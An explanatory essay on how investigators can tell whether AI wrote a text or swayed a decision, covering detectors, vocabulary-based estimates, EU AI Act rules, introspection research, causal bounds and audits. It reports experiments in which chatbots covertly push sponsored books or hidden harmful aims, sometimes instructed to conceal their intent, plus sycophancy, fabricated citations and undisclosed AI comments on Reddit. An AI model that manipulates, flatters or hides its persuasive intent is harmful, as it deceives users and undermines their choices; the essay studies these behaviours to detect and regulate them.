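The theorem doesn't establish that TV is small. Sadasivan and colleagues argue that TV shrinks as models get better at imitating people, and in their estimates for four sizes of GPT-2, a model from 2019, TV was smaller for larger models. But they had to collapse the vocabulary into five groups to make the calculation possible. Developers also now train chatbots to give answers that people rate highly, which may make their style less like ordinary human writing. The 2026 results are better evidence, because a detector that catches nearly every AI text and flags almost no human ones can exist only if TV is close to 1 for those texts. The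 bound is more worrying for lightly edited text, which is probably much closer to human writing, and matters less for watermarked text, because the watermark increases TV.

In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) accept the bound but object that it applies to a single sample. Suppose a turn of phrase appears in 60% of chatbot letters and 40% of human letters, and nothing else differs. TV is 0.2, so Ruth can learn little from one letter. But if she collects 100 letters from the same office and attributes them to a chatbot when more than half contain the phrase, she will be wrong less than 3% of the time, whether the author is a person or a chatbot.

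If the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of human and AI text is above 0, the TV between collections of n independent texts approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows. The number of texts needed for a given accuracy grows roughly as 1/TV², where TV is the distance for single texts. In one experiment, a simple detector's AUROC rose from 73% to 97% when it judged two passages together instead of one.

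This is a good answer for a social media account with thousands of posts, which is their own example, but Ruth has only one letter. A longer letter would help because it would give more sentences to test, but sentences in the same letter resemble each other and so add less information than independent ones. Combining letters from the same office works only if they have the same kind of author. If staff write some and chatbots write others, the combined result may reveal a mixture without showing whether a person or a chatbot wrote hers.

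### Estimating the AI share of a collection

The regulator can estimate how many letters AI helped to write without knowing which flags were wrong, as long as it knows the detector's error rates. In the example, the detector flagged 135 of the 1,000 letters, or 13.5%. It would have flagged 5% if people had written them all and 90% if chatbots had. The estimated AI share is therefore (0.135 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.10, which matches the true share even though a third of the flags were false.

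Liang and colleagues applied a similar idea to peer reviews for AI conferences. They took human reviews from before ChatGPT, had a language model write its own, and measured how often each adjective appeared in both sets. If an adjective appears in 1% of human sentences, 11% of AI sentences and 2% of sentences in the new reviews, then AI wrote about a tenth of the new sentences. Their method combines all the adjectives and finds the AI-written share that makes the observed text most probable. They estimated that AI had written or substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the review text at four conferences in 2023 and 2024. The estimates were higher for reviews submitted within three days of the deadline. Reviews for the Nature family of journals showed no significant sign of AI use.

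This method depends on the AI reviews being typical of what reviewers get from chatbots. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, avoided the problem by using no AI reference texts. They used more than 15 million biomedical abstracts to project how often each word would have appeared in 2024 if earlier trends had continued. An earlier version, *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary* (2024), reports that "potential" appeared in 4.5 percentage points more abstracts than expected, which suggests that AI processed at least 4.5% of them. The published study combines many such words and estimates that AI processed at least 13.5% of 2024 abstracts, and up to 40% in some groups. These estimates are minimums because AI can edit an abstract without adding any of the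 words.

The newest estimate is far higher. In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) analysed the full text of about 1.2 million papers and estimated that 89% of papers showed signs of AI writing or editing by the end of 2025. In passages of equal length, the figure was 68% for discussion sections and 32% for methods. These estimates compare how often large sets of words appear with how often they would be expected without AI. For example, "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts in December 2025, against an expected 33%. AI could add the word only to the 67% of abstracts that would otherwise have lacked it, so it must have touched at least 0.17/0.67, or 25%, of all abstracts to produce the 17-point excess.

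The 89% includes papers in which AI polished a single paragraph. It also depends heavily on how human habits from 2018 to 2022 are projected forward. Suppose people alone would have used at least one word from a set in 90% of papers, and the observed figure is 99%. The estimate is then 0.09/0.10, or 90%. If people have picked up chatbot vocabulary, so that the true human figure is now 95%, the estimate falls to 0.04/0.05, or 80%. Holzwarth and colleagues think such changes are smaller and slower than the effect of direct editing, and they note that over 70% of respondents to a publisher's survey in mid-2025 said they used AI to help them write. The exact share is uncertain, but a rise this large is hard to explain without AI use.

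### Invented citations

An AI sometimes leaves unintended evidence that it helped write a text, such as references to articles or court cases that don't exist. Language models can give these references plausible titles and real authors' names. People also make mistakes in citations, but they rarely invent a whole article by accident.

In May 2025, the US government's *Make America Healthy Again* report on children's health cited studies that did not exist, and some of its links contained a tag that ChatGPT adds to references. That July, two US federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, withdrew rulings after lawyers noticed errors such as false quotations. The errors prompted questions, but AI use was established only when the judges admitted, in letters published in October, that an intern had used ChatGPT for one ruling and a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, for the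 other.

An invented citation also shows that nobody checked that part of the text properly. Flawless citations are much weaker evidence of whether AI was used, because a careful official could have used it and checked every reference.

### The EU's marking duty

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide systems for generating text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026). Mondaq's *The EU AI Act's Transparency Rules Are Now Live* (2026) notes that the marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable where this is technically feasible, which it may not be for a very short text. Article 50 exempts tools that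 only assist with standard editing.

Organisations that use AI to publish text on matters of public interest have a separate duty to label it visibly. Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026) explains that they need no label if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Hamit's *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect* (2026) reports that checking only the spelling and grammar doesn't count as review. Violations can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

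The labelling duty wouldn't cover a private letter to Ruth. The marking duty could help her if the company used a chatbot that complies with it, but she would still need someone with the right detector to test the letter.

### Who wrote the letter and who made the decision

Even a perfect watermark would show Ruth only where the wording came from. The complaints manager may have read her file, decided to reject the complaint, and asked a chatbot to phrase the rejection politely. The chatbot would have written every sentence without affecting the outcome. Another manager might have asked a chatbot whether the complaint had merit, accepted its answer, and written the letter herself. An accurate detector would not flag that letter, even though the chatbot's answer had in effect decided the case.

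## Whether people notice that an AI has steered them

Psychologists have doubted since the 1970s that people can usually tell what influenced them. If an investigator asks the complaints manager whether the chatbot changed her mind about Ruth's case, or asks Ruth whether its answer made her choose shares, even an honest reply may be mistaken.

### What people know about their own reasons

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a survey in which 52 passersby picked the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the researchers asked directly whether it could have mattered, virtually everyone said no.

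In another of their studies, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name things such as a detergent. The pairs raised the average frequency of the expected answers, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they gave other reasons for their answers, such as that their mothers used Tide. When asked directly, about a third said the pairs had probably had an effect. These reports matched the real effects poorly. Nobody reported an influence for some words, and for others more people reported one than the pairs had probably affected.

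Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a choice by naming a cause that seems plausible, not by remembering how they made it. This can also make them report influences that didn't exist. More than half of the students who watched a film while a power saw ran outside said the noise had lowered their ratings of the film, but it had no detectable effect. Ruth's belief that the chatbot made her choose shares could likewise be a theory she formed after the fund fell.

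The studies have weaknesses, some of which Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge. They chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, and some of the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking study is about what causes a decision process, and that people may still know the process itself. A shopper might correctly report that she picked the pair that felt smoothest, without knowing that its position made it seem smoother.

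Good evidence suggests that people often know how they made a choice. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose between options with several attributes, such as homes to rent, and then describe how they had chosen. The researchers compared these descriptions with computational models of the choices. Accuracy varied a lot, but it was often high, and higher than a sample of decision scientists had predicted. Ruth may therefore be right that she cared more about growth than safety, without knowing that this was because the chatbot had barely mentioned the risk.

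### Choice blindness

People can give reasons for a choice they didn't make. In 2005, the psychologists Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After each choice, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and, for some pairs, asked for the reasons. In three of each person's 15 trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected instead.

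Participants noticed about 13% of the swaps at the time, and about a quarter if we include those who later said they had suspected something. When they didn't notice, most readily explained why they preferred the face they had turned down. One man said he liked the woman's earrings, although the woman he had chosen wore none. The researchers called this choice blindness, and later found it in choices of jam and tea and in political opinions.

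Critics point out that the faces in a pair may look alike and that little depends on the choice, so participants may forget which one they picked or may not want to accuse the experimenter of a mistake. Missing a swap is also a failure of attention or memory, and doesn't prove that the participant lacked insight into the original choice. In 2013, Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment, but for some choices an interviewer helped participants describe in detail how they had chosen. Participants detected 80% of the swaps when they had this help. Ruth would probably have given a more reliable account of why she chose the fund if someone had questioned her carefully that day.

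### One sponsored book in five

The most direct evidence about AI comes from a shopping experiment. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read ebooks to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. Software secretly picked one in five of the displayed books at random to be "sponsored", so the sponsored books were no better on average than the rest.

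Some participants used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The others talked to one of five language models (Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3 235b). In one version of the chat, the model showed the sponsored book first but described every book neutrally. In the other three, it tried to persuade people to take the sponsored book. One of these three included a warning to participants and labels on the sponsored books, and another included instructions for the model to hide its intent.

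| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Correct share of books named, among those reporting bias | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books on top | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored book first | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Chat, active persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Chat, persuasion with warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
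| Chat, persuasion with hidden intent | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. Switching from search to a neutral chat made no significant difference to how often people picked one, but instructing the model to persuade more than doubled the rate. The five models did not differ significantly.

To calculate the detection score, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed any bias or steering. Those who said yes named the books they thought the system had favoured, and their score was the share of these books that were really sponsored. Everyone else scored zero. Under active persuasion, 22.3% of participants said yes and their average score was 80.1%, so the average across all participants was roughly 17.9%. This is low mainly because most people noticed nothing.

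The score covers everyone, including people who noticed the steering and chose another book because of it, so it doesn't measure how many of the influenced people noticed. Of the 404 participants under active persuasion, 247 chose a sponsored book and 90 reported bias. Even if all 90 were among the 247, another 157 people chose a sponsored book and reported no bias. Some of them would have picked the same book anyway, so the AI did not influence all 157.

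An investigator can also use these figures to estimate how much weight to give a customer's testimony. Suppose the investigator initially thinks a shop is equally likely to have used the neutral chat or the actively persuasive one. Since 22.3% of customers report bias under persuasion and 10.7% report it in the neutral chat, a report of bias raises the probability that the shop used the persuasive chat from 50% to 68%. If the customer reports no bias, the probability falls only to 47%. A company could therefore gain little by pointing out that its customer had noticed nothing.

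### Hiding the intent, or labelling it

When the models were told to hide their intent, they became harder to detect but also less persuasive, and the share of people choosing a sponsored book fell by 20.5 percentage points. The models wrote on average 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others when persuading openly, but only 29 more when hiding their intent. They were also less likely to tie the book to the customer's own tastes. A company that wants to steer customers unnoticed may therefore have to accept a smaller effect. But the share of people choosing a sponsored book was still about 14 points higher with hidden persuasion than with the neutral chat, and the share who reported bias was not significantly higher.

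One reason the steering is hard to notice is that much of it was in how the model described the books that weren't sponsored. Customers chose sponsored books most often in conversations where the model added caveats about the alternatives or described them flatly. The researchers did not assign these tactics at random, so the tactics may not have caused the choices. Exaggerated praise may sound like a sales pitch, but a customer has to know something about a book to recognise that the model has undersold it. An auditor with the transcripts can compare the descriptions, as Salvi and colleagues did, and find a slant that the customer missed.

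With the labels, the share of participants choosing a sponsored book fell from 61.2% to 55.5%, which is not a statistically significant difference. The results are compatible with anything from a 15-point fall to a 4-point rise. The researchers also recruited participants for the labelled and hidden versions about two weeks after the others, so these groups may have differed in other ways.

It is also odd that 60% of people who had received a warning and could see the labels reported no bias. Some may have overlooked the labels, but others may have thought that an openly labelled promotion isn't bias. The 35.1% detection score could therefore understate how many people knew the chatbot was promoting certain books.

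### What people did after learning the truth

After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between versions. The researchers then told everyone about the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored, and let them decide again. In the version with active persuasion and no labels, 26 of the 152 people who had kept their book now took the dollar, and five who had taken the dollar now chose the book.

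Salvi and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the persuasion produced genuine conviction. They may be partly right, but the test is weak. More than 60% of participants preferred a dollar to a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40, so many can't have wanted their book very much. Those who had already taken the dollar couldn't show regret by giving up the book. The figures also include people who had chosen unsponsored books and had less to regret.

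A participant who happily keeps a sponsored thriller may still have been wronged. Perhaps the chatbot merely informed her about a book she likes, as a good bookseller would. But its exaggerated praise may still be shaping her opinion of the book, since she can learn who paid for a claim without learning whether it is true. She could also like the book but object to the secret sponsorship, which Akbulut and colleagues would call a process harm even if the outcome was good. We can't tell which of these is the case from her decision to keep the book.

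The debriefing suggests that the labels left something out. After it, the share of participants keeping their book fell by 5 points in the labelled version, about as much as in the other persuasive versions, even though these participants already knew which books were sponsored. But the debriefing also said the study was about manipulation, which may have put some people off their book more than the sponsorship did.

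### People who know that they were influenced

Many people report that an AI influenced them. *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (Tang and Shin, 2026) describes an experiment in which 179 people did everyday tasks with one of three chatbots. One was ordinary, one worked undisclosed advertisements into its answers, and one labelled its sponsored suggestions. For example, someone who asked for a diet and exercise plan might get a recommendation for a particular calorie-tracking app. The participants did not know that the study was about advertising.

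Half of the participants who saw labelled advertisements said they noticed no advertising language. Yet many participants said the AI had affected their decisions, and some said they had completely "outsourced" them to it. Many also preferred the answers with advertisements and found them friendlier and more helpful, although the advertisements made the chatbot 3% to 4% worse on many tasks. People can evidently know that a chatbot influenced them without knowing that an advertiser had influenced the advice.

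An experiment on Reddit revealed a similar gap. In the forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their view. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments there without telling anyone. Some were written as if by invented people, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. For others, a language model first used the earlier posts of the person it was answering to guess their age, gender and politics.

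According to the researchers' draft paper, the AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the rate of human ones. That comparison is uncertain because it was not a randomised test against human commenters and the draft never went through peer review. But awarding a delta is a public statement that a comment changed the user's mind, so the users who awarded them knew they had been influenced, though they thought a person had done it.

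The draft also said that no user had raised the concern that AI wrote the comments. Some may have suspected it without saying so, since the forum's rules forbid users to accuse one another of arguing in bad faith. The forum learned of the experiment in late April 2025 because the researchers had told the moderators about it in March. People running a propaganda campaign would have had no reason to do that. After an outcry, the researchers decided not to publish their results, and Reddit threatened legal action. Reddit also said it had detected many of the fake accounts, which suggests that a platform can find traces that its readers can't see.

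### Warnings during the conversation

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested a more detailed warning than a label. They had 488 people ask a chatbot for advice on a topic like managing money. The chatbot had a hidden harmful aim, such as pushing the person towards high-risk decisions. Before and after the conversation, participants rated the truth of a related statement from 0 to 100.

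About half of the participants used an interface called DISARM. After the chatbot's third reply, the interface displayed a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. It then tagged each manipulative reply with the kind of pressure used, such as emotional or social. Clicking on a reply highlighted the relevant words, named the tactic, and explained the hidden incentive it might serve. Beliefs moved an average of 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim without the interface and 3.3 points with it.

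This effect is much clearer than that of the book labels, perhaps because the labels identified only the product, while DISARM also explained how and why the chatbot was trying to persuade people. But the two experiments measured different things, and Smith and colleagues tested all parts of their interface together, so they can't say which part worked.

The interface would also be hard to use with a real chatbot, because it identified manipulative replies from the tactic and incentive that the researchers had their chatbot record before writing each reply. The researchers first tried to identify tactics from the text alone, but two researchers who labelled the same 100 replies agreed only moderately, with a kappa between 0.35 and 0.49 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). A language model's agreement with them was at most 0.11.

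Both groups talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the study can't show whether the warnings helped people recognise manipulation or made them distrust everything the chatbot said. That distrust could make people reject good advice. If a chatbot correctly told Ruth about the bond fund's high fees, a mistaken warning could lead her to ignore them and lose money. Giving the same warnings to people with an honest adviser would show how often this happens.

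Even participants who received no warning were somewhat suspicious. Before they learned of the chatbot's hidden aim, they rated the bias of its advice at an average of 4.3 on a seven-point scale, slightly above the midpoint. In an earlier pilot, people often recognised the manipulation unprompted, so the researchers made it subtler. How many people notice therefore depends partly on how blatant the manipulation is, and some who suspect a bias may still change their minds.

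People who know about the manipulation also don't necessarily object to it. Among the participants with DISARM, 40.5% of messages to the chatbot contained no resistance, and only 4.6% challenged its motives or accused it of manipulation. So if Ruth's transcript contains no complaint about the chatbot's enthusiastic language about shares, that is weak evidence that she didn't notice it.

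## Working out whether the AI changed the decision

The last of the four questions about Ruth's choice is whether she would have chosen differently without the chatbot. Asking her to choose again today can't settle it, because she now knows that the fund fell.

Statisticians consider two potential choices for each person, the one they would make with the AI and the one they would make without it. The AI influenced the person if the two differ. We can observe only one of these choices for each person, so we have to compare people who had the AI with people who didn't.

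### What a random trial measures

Suppose a coin toss decides whether each new customer of the pension company gets a chatbot or a leaflet. The two groups will be alike on average in age, savings, willingness to take risks and anything else that might affect the choice. If 50% of the chatbot group and 40% of the leaflet group choose shares, the chatbot raised the rate by 10 percentage points compared with the leaflet, give or take chance variation.

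The trial measures an average effect. The chatbot may have persuaded 10 customers in every 100 to choose shares and changed no other decisions. Or it may have persuaded 30 and put off 20 others who would have chosen shares after reading the leaflet. The trial would give the same result either way, although the chatbot changed 10 decisions in the first case and 50 in the second. If a customer chose shares after using the chatbot, the chance that it changed her decision is 10 in 50 in the first case and 30 in 50 in the second.

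### The probability of necessity

That chance is called the probability of necessity (PN). It is the probability that a person who was exposed to the AI and made a given choice would not have made it without the exposure. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, worked out what a trial can establish about it. If p1 is the rate of the choice with exposure, p0 is the rate without it, and p1 is at least as large as p0, then under random assignment:

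(p1 − p0) / p1 ≤ PN ≤ min(p1, 1 − p0) / p1

The experiment with sponsored books shows where these limits come from. When the chatbot actively persuaded customers, 61.2% chose a sponsored book, against 26.8% when it described every book neutrally. If the same 100 customers could be observed in both situations, about 61 would choose a sponsored book with persuasion and 27 without it. If persuasion put nobody off, the 61 would include all 27, and the other 34, or 56% of the 61, would have chosen a sponsored book because of the persuasion. At the other extreme, persuasion would put off all 27, and all 61 would be different customers who chose a sponsored book because of it. The results can't rule this out, because the two groups total 88, which is fewer than the 100 customers.

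Suppose an AI campaign raises a candidate's share of the vote from 50% to 53%. These figures add up to 103, so at least 3 voters in every 100 would support the candidate with or without the campaign. Therefore, at most 50 of the 53 who voted for the candidate did so because of the campaign.

| Comparison | Rate with exposure | Rate without | PN at least | PN at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books: active persuasion or neutral chat | 61.2% | 26.8% | 56% | 100% |
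| Books: persuasion with hidden intent or neutral chat | 40.7% | 26.8% | 34% | 100% |
| Invented election: campaign or no campaign | 53% | 50% | 6% | 94% |

Everyone in the two book comparisons talked to a chatbot, so these limits apply to the effect of the persuasion, not the effect of using AI. A larger trial would measure the two rates more precisely, but it would not close the gap between the limits. According to *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (2021), the limits cannot be narrowed without more information or further assumptions.

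One such assumption is that the exposure never puts anyone off, which Tian and Pearl call monotonicity. If it holds, PN equals the lower limit. The assumption may be roughly right for some advertising, but it is risky for persuasion, because recognising a sales pitch sometimes makes people avoid the product.

### More likely than not

Civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely than not to be true. *New bounds for the Probability of Causation in Mediation Analysis* (2017) translates this into a probability of necessity (PN) above 50%. The lower limit on PN passes 50% when the exposure more than doubles the rate of the choice, and Tian and Pearl note that courts have often used doubling as their test.

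Open persuasion multiplied the rate of choosing a sponsored book by 2.3, while persuasion with hidden intent multiplied it by only 1.5. A customer who bought a sponsored book after open persuasion could therefore meet the standard. A shop that told its chatbot to hide its intent would be harder to sue than one that let it persuade openly, because the weaker effect leaves more doubt about whether the chatbot changed any one customer's choice.

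That doubt does not clear the shop. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) warns that it is wrong to conclude that PN is below 50% just because the exposure less than doubles the rate. When intent is hidden, PN could be anywhere from 34% to 100%. But the customer normally has to prove her case, so she would probably lose without further evidence.

Even the stronger result passes only narrowly. The margins of error that Salvi and colleagues report are compatible with a lower limit anywhere from about 48% to 63%. The result also comes from people choosing an ebook, which is a poor guide to how people choose a pension.

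### Evidence about one person

The limits are more useful when the rates come from people who resemble the claimant. Nationality may matter, for example. Akbulut and colleagues found that Indian participants changed their minds or acted at significantly different rates from British or American participants in 22 of 24 comparisons.

The person's earlier preference probably matters more. Suppose a trial asks customers which fund they prefer before they see the chatbot or the leaflet. Among those who lean towards bonds, 30% end up choosing shares after the chatbot and 6% after the leaflet. Among those who lean towards shares, the figures are 95% and 90%. If a dated message to her brother shows that Ruth was leaning towards bonds the day before, PN is at least 80%, and that message could help her case more than the whole transcript. If the message shows that she was leaning towards shares, PN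 is between 5% and 11%, and the chatbot company has a strong defence.

Evidence about what happened between the advice and the choice tends to help less. Ruth might show, for example, that she opened the shares fund's page a minute after reading the answer. *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators* (2019) found that observing such intermediate steps may narrow the limits only modestly, even under ideal conditions.

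Ruth also differs from people in a trial because she chose to ask a chatbot. Tian and Pearl use an invented lawsuit over a drug to show how much this can matter. In a trial, 16 of every 1,000 patients who receive the drug die, compared with 14 of every 1,000 who don't, so PN is at least 12.5%. Outside the trial, 2 of the 1,000 patients who choose to take the drug die, compared with 28 of the 1,000 who decline it.

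The trial implies that 28 of these 2,000 patients would have died if none had taken the drug. 28 of the patients who declined it did die, so nobody who took it would have died without it. The drug therefore caused both deaths among those who took it, and PN is 100%.

Tian and Pearl admit they invented these numbers, and the calculation ignores sampling error. Still, it gives an investigator a reason to collect ordinary customer records as well as trial results. People who turn to a chatbot about their pension may be unusually undecided, and so easier to sway than the average person in a trial.

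### Why a transcript can't replace the comparison

Akbulut and colleagues' experiments suggest that reading the transcript of a conversation is an unreliable way to tell whether the AI changed the decision, although it takes less time and money than a trial. Far more manipulative language often made no significant difference to the outcome. A transcript full of manipulative tactics is therefore good evidence that the AI tried to manipulate someone, but much weaker evidence that it succeeded. The kind of language may matter more than the amount. Maligning other people and making participants doubt their surroundings were associated with more change, unlike appeals to fear and guilt, but these are only correlations.

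In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people in the United States and Britain ask the language model GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. In some conversations the model had a hidden aim, which could be harmful or benign. Before and after talking to the model, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a related statement.

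The researchers then applied prompts from four earlier projects on detecting manipulation and persuasion to the transcripts. Almost none of the resulting scores correlated significantly with how far people's ratings moved. The best score, a general rating of how persuasive the conversation was, had a correlation of only 0.14 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one).

Language models did better when the researchers gave them the transcript and the person's first rating and asked them to predict the second. The correlation between predicted and actual change ranged from 0.38 to 0.46 across four models, but their errors were large. The best model, GPT-4o, missed by 14.3 points on average. Participants moved by just under 16 points on average, so predicting no change for everybody would have been almost as accurate. Llama 3.1, the weakest on this measure, missed by 16.6 points, which is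 slightly worse than predicting no change. Adding the participants' demographics and personality scores made no consistent difference.

Better predictions would still not isolate the AI's influence, because the models were predicting how much a rating changed during a conversation, and some of that change would have happened anyway. People give slightly different answers when they rate the same statement twice, and they may reconsider a question just because someone asked it.

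### When the advice leans one way and the effect goes the other

A slant in the transcript can even suggest the wrong direction of influence. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) studied sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to flatter people and tell them what they seem to want to hear. Its 1,510 American participants each faced ten of 30 decisions, such as how to divide money between a savings account and a share fund. For each decision, participants said which way they were leaning and were randomly assigned to decide at once, talk to an ordinary chatbot, or talk to one whose instructions made it more sycophantic.

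The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic. About 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's initial leaning. Yet people with opposite leanings made more similar choices after the chat than without one. The gap between them shrank by 0.22 standard deviations, from about 1.03. Of the 249 experts whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82.3% predicted that the chatbot's sycophancy would harden participants' views.

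The likely explanation is that the chatbot also told people things they had overlooked. Their answers became more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. Sycophancy still had an effect. The more sycophantic chatbot, which chose supporting considerations 77% of the time, did not bring people significantly closer together.

So the choice of comparison matters here too. If Ruth was already leaning towards shares, a sycophantic chatbot may have left her more inclined to buy them than an even-handed adviser would have, but more cautious than she would have been with no adviser.

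The experiment does not show that flattery is harmless in general. The conversations lasted at most four minutes, and the chatbots earned no commission. Someone who talks to a flattering chatbot every evening for a year might respond differently.

### Judges who did and did not see a score

In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) studied real court hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, at which a judge decides whether an arrested person must deposit cash to be released before trial or can go free on a signed promise to return. A simple formula uses the person's age and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss court or commit a new crime, and a second formula recommends cash bail or release on a signature.

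Court staff calculated the scores for every case, but gave them to the judge only if the case number was even. This made the assignment effectively random, since only the clerk who assigned the numbers knew them in advance. In the first 1,891 cases, judges imposed cash bail 25.2% of the time without the scores and 25.6% of the time with them.

The scores appear to have changed some of the judges' decisions. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) compared the decisions with the recommendations, including those that no judge had seen. Judges agreed with the recommendation 75.5% of the time when they saw it and 69.9% when they did not, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

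Their counts also show that the average barely moved because the recommendations made judges more lenient in some cases and harsher in others, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. Where the formula recommended release on a signature, seeing the recommendation reduced the use of cash bail from 14.9% to 11.4%. Where it recommended cash bail, seeing the recommendation raised the rate from 43.3% to 51.6%.

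For someone who received cash bail after the judge saw the scores, the lower limit on PN is under 2% if we pool all the cases, but 16% if we include only those where the formula recommended cash bail. So at least about one in six people in the latter group would have avoided cash bail if the judge hadn't seen the recommendation, though nobody can tell which ones.

An auditor with only the court's records might make the opposite mistake and assume that a judge who saw a recommendation and followed it was influenced by it. Judges made the recommended decision about 70% of the time without seeing the recommendation, so most of the matching decisions would probably have matched anyway.

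Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no significant improvement in the judges' accuracy, measured by how well their decisions matched the arrested people's later behaviour. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of similar research, concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. The Dane County figures give some reason for caution about that conclusion where it rests on overall averages. The scores there also come from a short formula and are presented on a printout, and a chatbot that argues for a recommendation might have more effect.

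### How many people a trial needs

Small effects are hard to detect even when they matter a great deal. Researchers usually want a trial with 80% power, which means an 80% chance of finding an effect of a given size if it exists. With the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

n = 7.85 × [p1(1 − p1) + p0(1 − p0)] / (p1 − p0)²

This gives about 4,350 people in each group, or 8,700 in total, for the campaign that moves a vote from 50% to 53%. Open persuasion affects book choices so strongly that about 30 people in each group would be enough. The Dane County trial had about 945 cases in each group, so it could easily have missed a change of 3 points in the overall rate of cash bail.

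A shift of 3 points could decide an election, but to detect one that small, researchers need either thousands of volunteers or the help of a platform that already has thousands of users. Around the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of thousands of consenting Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. After three months, they found no significant effect on the users' political polarisation.

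An experiment on X suggests one reason why. In a study published in *Nature* in 2026, Germain Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched to the algorithmic feed took more conservative positions on some issues, but those who switched away from it did not shift in the other direction. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was turned off.

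People who lose access to an AI system are therefore not in the same position as people who never used it. If a company took its chatbot away from customers who had relied on it for years and their choices stayed the same, the chatbot might still have shaped those choices before it was removed.

### What Article 5 of the AI Act requires

The EU's ban on manipulative AI, in force since February 2025, also includes a counterfactual test. Article 5 of the AI Act covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The technique must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision, causing them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

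Because the ban covers aims as well as effects, an instruction to deceive customers would be important evidence. But the wording refers to a decision that people would not otherwise have taken, so an attempt that changed nobody's mind may not breach the ban.

The article covers distortion of a group's behaviour as well as one person's, which should make a regulator's task easier than Ruth's. To get compensation, Ruth has to show that the chatbot probably changed her own choice. A regulator could rely on the average effect across customers. If a trial showed that a deceptive chatbot raised the share of customers choosing an unsuitable fund by 5 percentage points, then among 100,000 similar customers it would have changed at least 5,000 decisions, even though nobody could identify which ones.

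Harm is more difficult to establish by experiment. The book trial found a very large change in behaviour, but an unwanted ebook is hardly a significant harm. Such trials must keep the stakes low for ethical reasons. A regulator would therefore have to combine a trial with evidence of what real customers lost, and argue that people respond to the chatbot in much the same way when their own savings are at risk.

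Akbulut and colleagues recommend that developers also count manipulative attempts before release, when nobody has yet lost money. After release, an outsider who wants to know the chatbot's effect has to run it with and without the suspect instruction, and the company must provide the access to do so.

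## Auditing AI systems that are in use

An outside auditor can question the chatbot without the company's help, as any customer would. Auditors can also study conversations that users hand over, rely on the company's analysis of its own logs, or reconstruct an incident afterward.

### Asking questions through test accounts

Suppose a consumer group opens 200 accounts, invents a customer for each, and asks the pension chatbot which fund to take. Half of the invented customers are 30 years old, half are 60, and they are otherwise alike. If the chatbot recommends shares to 80 of the younger customers and 79 of the older ones, it apparently ignores age, which a pension adviser should consider. The group has only black-box access, meaning it can send the system inputs and read its outputs, but can't see its code, weights or logs.

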